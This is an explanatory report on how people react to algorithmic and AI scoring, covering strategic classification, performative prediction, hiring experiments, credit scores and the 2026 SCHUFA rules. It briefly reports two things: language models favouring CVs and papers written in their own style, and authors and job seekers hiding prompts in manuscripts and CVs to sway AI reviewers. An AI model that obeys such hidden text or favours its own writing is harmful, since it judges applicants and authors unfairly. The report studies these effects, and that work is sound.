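These findings apply less directly to AI-driven scoring of job applicants and borrowers, because a law school's rank is public. Much of the pressure that Sauder and Espeland described comes from the many people who see the rank. An applicant's score from an AI hiring tool usually goes to one employer, and the applicant may not know it exists. Public ratings of individuals, such as drivers' star ratings, are closer to the law school case.

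Rankings are also zero-sum, since one school can rise only if another falls, which is why schools kept sending out brochures. Job applicants are in the same position if an employer uses a language model to pick five candidates out of 500 for interview, and each has a reason to do whatever the others are doing. A lender with a fixed cut-off, by contrast, can approve everyone who reaches it.

The deans knew the weights and received a new result every year, so they could work out which changes improved their rank. A person rejected by an AI system may get no score or explanation and has to guess. This makes precise gaming like Temple's much harder for an individual, but people may put just as much effort into following rumours about what the system rewards.

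Schools could also assign staff to the problem. Few individuals can do that, but they can buy help, as people did in the trade in authorised-user accounts, or ask a language model to rewrite an application. Individual applicants have no careers office to reorganise or scholarship budget to divert, so two of the three effects on law schools have no close equivalent for them.

The self-fulfilling prophecy carries over more readily to individuals, and may be stronger for them. A borrower with a low score pays more interest, which makes the next payment harder to meet, whereas Wisconsin still had more than 1,500 applicants after falling twenty places.

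Individuals have the least power when they refuse to be scored. The law schools won a new formula because the most famous ones acted together and the magazine's list would have looked odd without them. A tenant who won't let a landlord's screening company score her has no such leverage, because the landlord can offer the flat to the next person.

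## When does reacting to a score improve the person, and when only the number?

A law school can raise its employment rate by helping its graduates find jobs or by paying them to sit in the library. The choice depends on what each option costs and how much it would improve the school's ranking. Computer scientists study such choices in strategic classification, the mathematics of scoring people who can change their data by spending effort or money.

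### A game with two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. If an admissions office used the number of books to pick pupils, parents who knew the rule could cheaply fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The paper models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Contestant sees the rule and may change his data, at a cost that both players know. He changes it if acceptance is worth more to him than the cost of the cheapest change that would secure it. Jury wants her decision on the altered data to match the right decision on the original data. An attic full of books doesn't change the right decision, because the child is no better at school than before.

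A lender might want to approve everyone whose true score, the score they would have if they did nothing to influence it, is at least 50. Approval is worth 100 euros to each applicant, and each extra point costs 10 euros. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 50, an applicant with a true score of 47 spends 30 euros on three points and gains 70 euros overall. An applicant at 40 would break even by spending 100 euros, and we assume that they do so. An applicant at 39 would have to spend 110 euros, so they don't try. The lender therefore approves everyone with a true score of 40 or more.

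A lender that expects applicants to buy points can raise the cut-off from 50 to 60. An applicant at 49 then needs eleven points, which cost more than approval is worth, while one at 50 needs only ten and buys them. The lender approves exactly the people it wanted, but those at 50 to 59 have to pay for extra points even though they were already qualified. If there is one applicant at each whole score, the total spent is 550 euros under either cut-off, but raising it shifts that expense from ten unqualified people to ten qualified ones.

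The lender's task is easy here because the costs are simple. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best possible rule for a broad family of costs, including cases like the books, where a change costs only the price of the extra books. For costs in general, they proved that finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no known method can find one quickly in every case.

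### Who pays for a safer cut-off

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden of a rule as the average, over all qualified people, of the least each would have to spend to be accepted. They proved that if a lender becomes more accurate than it would be with the cut-off that ignores gaming, the social burden must rise. The proof assumes that looking like a better risk always costs something and that looking like a worse one is free. Under those conditions, the lender can gain accuracy only by raising the cut-off, and a higher cut-off costs more to reach.

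The lender can also set the cut-off halfway, at 55. Five unqualified applicants (those at 45 to 49) are then approved, but the qualified ones spend only 150 euros in total instead of 550. Milli and colleagues argue that the right cut-off depends on the setting. After a natural disaster, for example, people who need aid may find it very hard to change their data, but an aid organisation that ignores gaming will waste supplies that others need.

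The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the cut-off widened the gap between what creditworthy people in each group would have to spend to reach it. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed what it costs to gain a point, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

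Some people can also buy points more cheaply than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups with different costs and a decision-maker who must apply the same rule to both. If a point in the loan example costs 5 euros in group A and 10 euros in group B, members of A can gain twenty points for 100 euros, while members of B can gain only ten.

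| Cut-off | Lowest true score approved in group A | Lowest true score approved in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 65 | 45 | 55 |
| 70 | 50 | 60 |

With a cutoff of 65, the lender approves unqualified members of A and refuses qualified members of B. Hu and colleagues found more generally that the decision-maker's best rule wrongly admits some members of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some members of the disadvantaged group.

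Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidising group B, an obvious remedy, leaves both groups worse off. This can happen in the loan example. Suppose the lender has set the cut-off at 60 because it is very reluctant to lose good borrowers. It then pays half of group B's costs, so that a point costs everyone 5 euros, and raises the cut-off to 70, where it makes no mistakes in either group. An applicant from B with a true score of 55 used to spend 50 euros and now spends 75, even with the subsidy. Nobody in B gains, and everyone in B with a true score from 51 to 69 loses. In A, people at 41 to 49 lose an approval that was worth paying for, and those at 50 to 69 pay more than before.

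### When effort goes into the real thing

In all these results, every reaction counts as gaming. Hu and colleagues use preparation courses for the SAT, an American college admissions test, as an example of effort that raises only the number, though they note that the courses also teach some of the material. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) allows for both effort that raises only the number and effort that improves the person. In its model, people divide a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the results and wants a rule that makes the useful activities worth choosing.

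Their example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the two count equally, an hour of studying raises the average by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5, so the student studies. When points rise in proportion to effort, studying raises the grade most as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of it.

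It matters whether the student can get the same marks in less time without studying. Matching one hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. If studying added only 1 point to each mark, a total of 40 minutes of cheating and copying would replace the hour, and no choice of weights would make the student study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this holds generally. A plain weighted sum of the results can induce the desired effort unless an easier substitute for that effort exists, in which case no rule that rewards better results can induce it. A complex learned model therefore has no advantage over a points table for this purpose. The missing-income row in the scorecard fails the test badly, because leaving a box empty is much easier than earning more.

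The same reasoning suggests combining measures that rise together only when something really improves. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in at its address, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors. A platform that counts both gives the owner more reason to improve the food.

The evaluator decides which effort counts as desirable, and some reactions are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on a child-welfare risk-assessment tool that included a family's use of public services. Eubanks argued that such a tool could lead parents to avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of being labeled high-risk. Those parents would not be deceiving anyone, but their children would be worse off.

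### Retraining on people who have already reacted

Few lenders work out in advance how applicants will react. More often, they wait for new data and refit the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines where this refitting leads. A prediction is performative when it changes the outcomes or the population it predicts. For example, a low credit score brings higher interest, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which the population changes because people alter their data.

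Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues make the population depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the population that results from using it. The performative risk is the average error on that population:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one person's data and outcome, ℓ measures the error, and E is the average. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the population that results from using it, so retraining would not change it.

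In the loan example, refitting leads the lender to a stable cut-off of 55, although the optimal one is 60. The lender starts with a cut-off of 50 and later learns who was really qualified. Only one of the eleven people who showed a score of 50 was, so it raises the cut-off to 51. Applicants adjust, the lender refits, and this repeats until the cut-off reaches 55. Eleven people now show a score of exactly 55, of whom six are qualified and five are not, so on these data a higher cut-off would lose more good borrowers than bad ones. The lender can't discover by refitting that 60 is better, because its data don't show that the five unqualified people would give up if the cut-off were 60.

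An optimal model is not necessarily good for the borrowers either. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction, and the same formula can describe loans. Suppose that 70% of a risky group default when the bank forecasts 50% for everyone, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises interest enough to add 0.2 points to the default rate. A forecast of 70% then produces 74% defaults, a new forecast of 74% produces 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the forecast is correct. The forecast with the lowest performative risk, however, is about 83%, which produces defaults of about 77%. That forecast is too high, but the higher interest makes more of the group default, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

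Retraining settled quickly in that case because the population reacted only mildly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε is the most the population can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and β is how quickly the error's slope can change when the model or the data change. When this condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one.

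If people react more strongly, retraining may never settle. If drivers trust a traffic app completely, they avoid a road when the app forecasts a jam, and the road stays clear. The app then forecasts a clear road, so everyone takes it and causes a jam. One of the paper's examples has this form, and the retrained model flips between 1 and 0 forever.

Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk, including some where retraining reliably leads to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that the data it produces cannot show to be suboptimal. It also shows how to find predictors that shape people's outcomes and still pass every accuracy check a computer could run in reasonable time.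 A lender's good track record is therefore weak evidence that its rule is good. Finding the best rule is hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) examines how hard it is to find even a stable rule or one that no small change would improve.

### Phone habits in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built a similar app and tested it on 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations barred them from lending, so they paid people for appearing to have a certain trait.

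The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use and set each participant a weekly challenge. Some challenges paid people to change a single habit, for example by offering 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. The researchers used these to measure how easily people could change each habit. Later challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, say, that the participant had a high income. The researchers randomly varied how much they told people about the rule behind the guess.

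An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gives figures for single habits. Offering one more cent per text message produced about 25 more texts a week, while offering one more cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Participants also found it harder to change their incoming messages and calls than their outgoing ones, presumably because incoming ones depend on someone else. Changing habits was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th, the kind of inequality Hu and colleagues had assumed.

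Björkegren and colleagues used these measurements to build a scoring rule that allows for gaming before it happens. In their model, people change a habit in proportion to its weight in the score and in inverse proportion to how hard it is to change. The rule therefore gives less weight to habits that are easy to fake, even if they predicted well before anyone had a reason to fake them. It performs worse than an ordinary model on old data but better once people react.

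Telling people the rule reduced the performance of the standard models by 23%, but of the robust ones by only 9.3%. The second figure has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true loss could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. The result still weakens the argument for secrecy long made by Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. A lender that first measures what people can fake can publish its rule and lose less accuracy than it fears.

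Some traits were much harder to predict than others. In the 2020 version, a model using twelve phone habits explained about 76% of the differences in overall phone activity, but only about 2% of those in income and in intelligence test results. A lender's losses might therefore differ, depending on how well its data predict repayment. For traits such as income, the experiment measured only gaming, because sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer.

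### Drivers who behave better

In car insurance, driving better may be the easiest way to raise the score. Some insurers offer a possible discount to customers who install a device that tracks their driving for a limited period. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied such a programme at a large American insurer. They had data on more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, a summary by NBER, which published the paper.

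Drivers who joined the insurer's monitoring programme became 30% safer while it monitored them. Safer drivers were also more likely to join, so a simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored customers would have exaggerated the effect. Jin and Vasserman separated the change in driving from the difference in who joined, and estimated that the programme produced large gains in profit and welfare.

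Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition helps explain the difference from Kenya. A phone user can send fifty pointless texts, but a driver can do little to reduce the hard braking recorded by the device except leave more room or drive more slowly, and both reduce the risk of a crash. The score also rewards several habits that improve together when someone drives carefully.

The 30% figure applies to volunteers during a limited period. It may not hold for drivers whose insurer forces them to take part, or after the device is removed. A driver who brakes gently for the discount has improved, but she hasn't necessarily adopted the standard as her own. Most customers also had to be persuaded, so the insurer offered large discounts to get people to join.

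A score can lead people to improve only if they know about it. The technology reporter Kashmir Hill (2024) described how American insurers can obtain scores based on speeding, hard braking, phone use and late-night driving, which drivers themselves have difficulty finding. A driver who has never heard of the score has no reason to respond by braking more gently. Even a nurse who knows about the score may have to give up a night-shift job to improve the part based on late-night driving.

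### Where the models go wrong

The basic game assumes that people know the rule, but most scorers keep theirs at least partly secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that this can hurt the scorer too. Suppose the lender sets a secret cut-off of 60 and relies on qualified people to raise their scores to reach it. Applicants hear a rumour that the cut-off is 58, so those at 50 to 57 raise their scores only to 58, and those at 58 and 59 do nothing. The lender then refuses all ten, who are the borrowers it designed the rule to accept.

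People also don't calculate as precisely as Contestant does. Milli and colleagues concede that real people are unlikely to find the best response and that knowledge of a rule spreads gradually. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully know the rule or which actions affect which results. Incomplete knowledge can hinder improvement as well as gaming, since a borrower who wrongly believes that closing old accounts helps may put honest effort into the wrong thing.

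Gradual learning is also a problem for performative prediction, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same population, whenever someone uses it. A rule that nobody could game in its first month may be easy to game a year later, after someone has posted the trick online. A trick can also suddenly become easier. A polished application letter used to take an evening or a paid adviser, and a language model can now write one in seconds. A scorer that measured how hard gaming was before such a change would give too much weight to the letter afterwards.

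In the retraining example, the lender could also learn who was qualified among everyone who applied. Real lenders, like those that bought the first scorecards, have repayment records only for people they approved, so retraining may never reveal that a cut-off is too high.

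## Do people behave differently when they know an AI is judging them?

In the models of gaming, people know or can guess the rule that scores them. But a job applicant who is told that "an AI" will assess her may know nothing about how it will do so. In several experiments, participants all did the same task, and only the judge they expected varied. Simply being told that an AI would judge them changed people's behaviour, although many of the changes were small.

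### The AI assessment effect

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human to. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

In a pilot study, researchers advertised a job for an event planner twice on Upwork, a platform for freelancers. They said in one advertisement that an AI would assess applicants and in the other that a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 applicants averaged 4.41 when they expected an AI and 4.02 when they expected a human. This is weak evidence by itself, because the platform did not allow proper random assignment and the wording of the question reminded applicants who they had to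 convince.

The controlled studies found the same pattern. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and described how they would approach a task. On seven-point scales, those who expected an AI to assess them scored higher for analytical thinking (6.00 against 5.59) and lower for intuition (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a human. The effect also appeared among 1,166 people who matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. It was stronger among younger people, but knowing more about AI made no clear difference.

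People can change answers like these without consequence, so Goergen and colleagues also ran a study in which the answers determined who could join a pool of research participants. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. People who expected an algorithm to judge them ranked the analytical traits higher, with a median total of 16, compared with 18 for those who expected a person.

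In the Upwork pilot, the gap was a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. This means that if you picked one applicant at random from each group, the one who expected an AI would give the more analytical answer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 62% in the college study and about 54% to 59% in the four studies that used the ranking task. These differences are too small for an employer to tell from one person's answers which judge that person had expected.

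### Would different people get the job?

A small average shift can still matter to people near a cut-off. In another study, Goergen and colleagues asked 1,138 people to describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. Some expected an AI to assess them one time and a human the other. The researchers calculated that 27% of participants would get a job only under AI assessment if the employer required an analytical score above 6 out of 7.

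The 27% is not an estimate of how many real hiring decisions would change, because no employer hired or rejected anyone in this study and the researchers chose the cut-off of 6 as an example. That cut-off was close to the average score (people who switched between judges averaged 6.00 with an AI and 5.52 with a human), so a modest shift moved many of them across it. Some would probably have crossed anyway, because people rarely answer the same questions identically twice. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

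The same study included people who described themselves without any assessment. They averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adjust their answers for a human too, but the shift was more than twice as large for an AI. Those who expected an AI also rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, effort, and ethical and social considerations than those who expected a human.

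### What people think AI wants

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a common belief that AI rewards analytical traits. In the college study, participants rated how strongly the judge would favour analytical over intuitive qualities, and gave the AI 5.79 out of 7 and the human 4.19. This gap is much larger than the gap in how they presented themselves.

Two further experiments tried to change the belief. In the first, some participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then ranked the analytical traits about as low as people who expected a human judge did. In the second, some participants read that it was wrong to think algorithms could not process emotions and intuition, and wrote down a reason why someone might focus on those qualities. This reversed the effect, with a median total of 21 for this group, 20 for people who expected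 a human, and 19 for those who expected an algorithm and had read nothing about it.

These experiments are good evidence that the belief causes the behaviour, but they have two weaknesses. Many more people dropped out of the groups with a writing task than out of the other groups (196 against fewer than 30 in each of the others in the first experiment), so those who stayed may have been unusually cooperative. The text in the second experiment also came close to telling participants which traits to emphasise.

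The studies measured only how people described themselves for a few minutes, so they do not fully support de Bellis's claim, quoted in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), that "we become what we believe AI wants to see". A person who claims to be analytical on a form may be as intuitive as ever at work.

### Writing captions for ChatGPT

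*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) examined what people produce for an AI judge. The researchers recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and had each of them write captions for 20 photographs of daily life. Half expected ChatGPT to judge their captions, and the other half expected a graduate student. In both groups, captions were to be judged on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. Each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar, so it made no difference whether people thought one judge was more lenient.

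Both ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption, whichever judge its writer had expected.

| Average result | Writer expected a human | Writer expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Writing time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

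The students and ChatGPT seem to disagree about which group did better because the students rewarded length more. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about one point from the students but only half a point from ChatGPT. Among captions of equal length, both gave lower grades to those written for ChatGPT, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

Whether this counts as worse work depends on what the employer wants. People wrote more in response to the AI judge, and the students, who valued length, gave the longer captions slightly higher grades overall. An employer who wants short, careful captions would lose more by switching to an AI judge.

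People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions pasted text twice as often, which suggests that they used outside tools, including chatbots, more. But Almog and colleagues don't think this explains the lower quality. The students gave pasted captions higher grades, so the extra pasting should have improved the group's results. When the researchers looked at pasted and typed captions separately, ChatGPT also gave lower grades to the captions written for it.

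The argument is weaker for the students' grades, which no longer differed significantly when the researchers separated the captions in this way without also adjusting for length. Pasting is also an imperfect sign of outside help. When the researchers offered participants a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag their captions, 13 people who had never pasted anything predicted that it would.

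Almog and colleagues suggest that a human's approval may be a reward in itself. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, people judged by a human averaged 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for people judged by ChatGPT.

The experiment was run in November 2024 with GPT-4o. That was the most advanced ChatGPT model at the time, but it is now two years old and far behind current ones. People who have since seen what newer models notice in a text might take more care. Even if they don't, the savings may outweigh a modest loss of quality for employers, since ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67, while the students cost $6,480.

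### Who applies

Knowing that an AI will judge them can also make some job applicants more likely to drop out and others less likely to. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web developer job in the winter of 2021–22. They invited all 726 applicants to a written online interview, telling some that AI software would evaluate their answers and others that a hiring team would. Among those told to expect a hiring team, 52% of women and 60% of men completed the interview. Among those told to expect AI, about 69% of women and 48% of men did. A separate survey suggested that women in the technology sector expected less bias from AI than from human recruiters.

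A larger experiment in 2024 found a much weaker reaction to the AI label. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 3,000 applicants for three kinds of technology job. The share who continued was 85% when applicants only had to confirm their interest, 68% when they had a live online interview, and 40% when they had to record their answers alone. Telling people that AI would evaluate the recording lowered completion by only three more percentage points, which could be due to chance. Women were less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but telling applicants that AI would judge them made no clear difference to this gap. Because the two experiments used different interview formats, comparing them cannot show whether applicants had become used to AI in the meantime.

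Many applicants will choose an AI interviewer when given the option. In a field experiment reported in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms*, either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed 70,000 applicants for real jobs. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five of those who could choose picked the AI, perhaps because it was more convenient. But human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so these applicants were not choosing to be judged by an AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) adds that the experiment covered one recruitment company and mostly entry-level service jobs.

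### When anyone can write a good letter

Applicants now also use AI to write their applications. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million applications from the months before and after the launch. Before the launch, workers whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to hear back from the employer. Afterwards, this link weakened by 52%, and the link between a tailored letter and a job offer disappeared.

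Employers could not see who had used the button. Letters written with it lost 70% of their value, but those written without it also lost 36%, so workers who still spent time on their letters got less credit for the effort. Employers instead paid more attention to the platform's reputation score, which favours established workers over newcomers.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same platform to find out why the letters had been useful. Tailoring a letter used to take effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers valued tailoring, and a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Once AI writing tools spread, a tailored letter no longer predicted success on the job.

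Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation also predicted a 5% fall in average wages, but Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or total hires in the first months after the launch. The loss of the signal is well documented, but its effect on who gets hired has so far only been estimated with a model.

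Employers can use AI to recover some of the lost information. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested AI interviews for junior technical jobs. About 21% of the applicants who completed one for a programming job had listed a required skill on their CV that the AI found no sign of. In another experiment, recruiters chose candidates from CVs alone or from CVs and a report on the AI interview. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed a final interview with a human who did not know how they had been selected, compared with 29% of the others. However, the AI interview took applicants 30 to 40 minutes, and three quarters of the people invited never completed it.

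### Do models prefer their own writing?

Applicants have a reason to let a chatbot rewrite even a good CV if the employer's model favours text like its own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common and had several language models produce new versions. Most of the models chose their own version over the human one, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs.

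The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, and newer ones may behave differently. Employers can also reduce the bias by telling a model to ignore where a CV came from, or by combining its vote with those of smaller models. These methods cut the preference by 17% to 63%.

Scientists face the same problem when they submit papers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, were almost entirely AI-generated. In a sample of reviews, the AI-written ones gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human-written ones. In an experiment, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than comparable human-written ones. For the 15 pairs of papers with the largest score gaps, human judges more often preferred the human-written paper.

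The evidence from real reviews is less clear. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. But AI-assisted papers received lower scores on average, and AI-assisted reviews tended to give middling scores, which helps weak papers most. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that the apparent favouritism disappears once paper quality is taken into account.

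Some authors have tried to sway AI reviewers with text that human readers cannot see. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 such manuscripts in July 2025. Job seekers have tried the same with CVs. Some teachers use hidden text to catch students who give their assignments to a chatbot.

### The side effect of disclosure

Goergen and colleagues point out that new laws, such as the EU AI Act, an Illinois law on video interviews and New York City's Local Law 144, require organisations to be open about their use of AI assessment. Candidates need this information to object or ask how the system works. But in the experiments, telling people about the AI assessment changed how they behaved. Disclosure can therefore make candidates' answers less representative of what they are normally like.

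Not telling people that an AI is assessing them would not restore natural behaviour, because people guess. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken a game-based test from Equalture, a recruitment software company. The company had not told them who or what assessed them, but most suspected an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected one, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, although the link was weak.

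More detailed disclosure might help, since people who know only that the judge is an AI rely on their own assumptions about what it rewards. The commercial tool in the 2024 hiring experiment analyzed only interview transcripts and scored qualities such as communication, adaptability and composure. An applicant who tried to sound as logical as possible, or worried about the lighting in the video, was misdirecting their effort. A short notice about what the tool measured could have prevented this.

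However, a detailed notice can help people game the score, as it did in the Nairobi phone experiment. If a screening model gave higher scores to its own writing, an employer that named the model would be telling applicants which chatbot to use for their CVs. Disclosing what a system measures is safer when the easiest way to score well is to be good at the job.

Many organisations tell applicants that AI handles the first stages and a human makes the final decision. Goergen and colleagues also tested this wording. In the ranking task, the median total was 18 for AI alone, 19 for AI followed by a human, and 20 for a human alone, so promising a human decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

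Many conferences and journals require scientific authors to disclose their own use of AI. Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changed only the statement about AI use, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI systems, including current models. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change the ratings. But three of the six systems gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper, with the authors checking each step.

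In a simulated conference where a single AI reviewer made the decisions and only one paper disclosed using such an agent, the significant penalties raised the risk of rejection for an otherwise accepted paper by 8 to 18 percentage points. Authors who rely heavily on AI therefore have a reason to understate their use, and many authors already don't disclose it. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that, in journals in early 2025, papers with statistical signs of AI use outnumbered papers that disclosed it by about 40 to one.

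## How do people come to run their lives by a score?

The applicants and caption writers in those experiments adjusted to a judge for a few minutes. Credit scores and platform ratings last for years and matter whenever people want a loan, a flat or another client. Some people plan around the score, putting off a purchase or keeping an account they no longer want. This may be ordinary prudence. It becomes internalisation when people think less of themselves for falling short, like the man with the step counter. An observer can't easily tell the two apart, because both can lead to the same behaviour.

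### Twelve criteria

People can plan around a score more precisely when they know its rules. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, published the rules of its new score in March 2026. SCHUFA is a private company with data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. Its new score ranges from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria, much like the scorecard that put Anna ahead of Boris.

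Since 2008, SCHUFA had shown consumers a general "Basisscore" while selling banks, shops and phone companies separate scores for their industries, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. With the new score, consumers and companies see the same number, and anyone can check the calculation.

A person with no payment defaults gets 264 points, the most for any criterion. Several other criteria depend on how long an arrangement has lasted or how often the person has asked for a new one.

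| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Time at current address | 0 at first, 6 from seven months, 63 at ten years, 94 at twenty |
| Requests and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 117 for none, 82 for one, 44 for two, 0 for three or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 at first, 12 at one year, 49 at ten, 69 at twenty; 18 with no contract |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 at first, 23 at one year, 59 at five, 81 at fifteen; 24 with no card |
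| Credit checks by shops, phone companies and other firms outside banking in the past year | 99 for none or one, 71 for two, 40 for three, 0 for four or more |

### What a move costs

Suppose Clara has 830 points. She has lived in the same flat and had the same current account, with an overdraft, for ten years. She has no credit card and hasn't applied for anything in the past year. Then she moves across town. SCHUFA removes her 63 address points, on the grounds that people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. This leaves her with 767.

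The top band runs from 776 to 999, according to Expatica, a website for people living abroad. Clara therefore drops out of it, although she pays her bills as before. After seven months she regains six points but is still three short. A neighbour who started with 850 could make the same move and stay in the top band.

Changing banks can lower a person's SCHUFA score more than moving home. A new current account lowers Clara's score by 35 points for a year under SCHUFA's rules on requests and new contracts. If she closes the old account and it drops out of her file, the new one becomes her oldest bank contract, and SCHUFA gives no points for a bank contract in its first three months. If the new account comes with her first credit card, she also loses the 24 points that SCHUFA gives people who have no card.

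| What Clara does | Points lost at first |
|---|---|
| Moves after ten years at one address | 63 |
| Opens a new current account | 35 |
| Closes the old one | 49 |
| Takes a first credit card with the new account | 24 |
| All four within 28 days | 171 |

The card doesn't add to the 35 points Clara loses for the new account, because SCHUFA counts requests and contracts within 28 days only once. A year later she regains the 35 points, but the card is worth 23, one point less than having no card. She would have to keep it longer before it helped her.

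Huertas notes that a person who has just settled a payment default has 100 points for payment record instead of 264. This loss of 164 points is slightly smaller than Clara's loss of 171, even though Clara has paid everybody on time. The comparison somewhat understates the penalty for defaulting, since SCHUFA calculates no score at all while the debt is unpaid, and 112 of the points are still missing two years after it is settled.

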